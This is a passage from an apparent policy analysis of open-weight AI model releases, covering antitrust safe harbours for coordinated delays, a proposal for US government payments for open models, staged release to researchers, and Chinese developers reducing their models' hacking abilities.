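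The safe harbour might help with the problem of one developer publishing while the others wait. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, and the proposal would legally allow them to cooperate on safety. It is not clear that the safe harbour would cover an agreement to hold back comparable models for the same two months, especially since the aim of the trade is to get more open models out. It also would not bind Chinese developers.

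Hedlin would rather the US government pay for open models directly, by committing tens of billions of dollars to companies and paying them only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Some of these companies struggle to raise money because they give the weights away, so a delay would hurt them more than it would hurt Google. Although Hedlin does not suggest it, the safety standards could require companies to release weights to researchers first, and the payment could let a small developer afford the delay.

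The July letter calls on policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and does not discuss staged release, so a developer could choose to release weights to researchers first without contradicting it. Two of the signatories, Meta and Mistral, have given weights to a limited group. But the signatories would probably oppose a law requiring every developer to do so.

Some Chinese developers are now limiting the model instead of the audience. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their most advanced models because of the risks of open weights. This approach needs no vetting, has no restricted stage that could leak, and need not delay the release. But it weakens the model for defenders as much as for attackers, and the reduction lasts only if people cannot easily train the ability back in.
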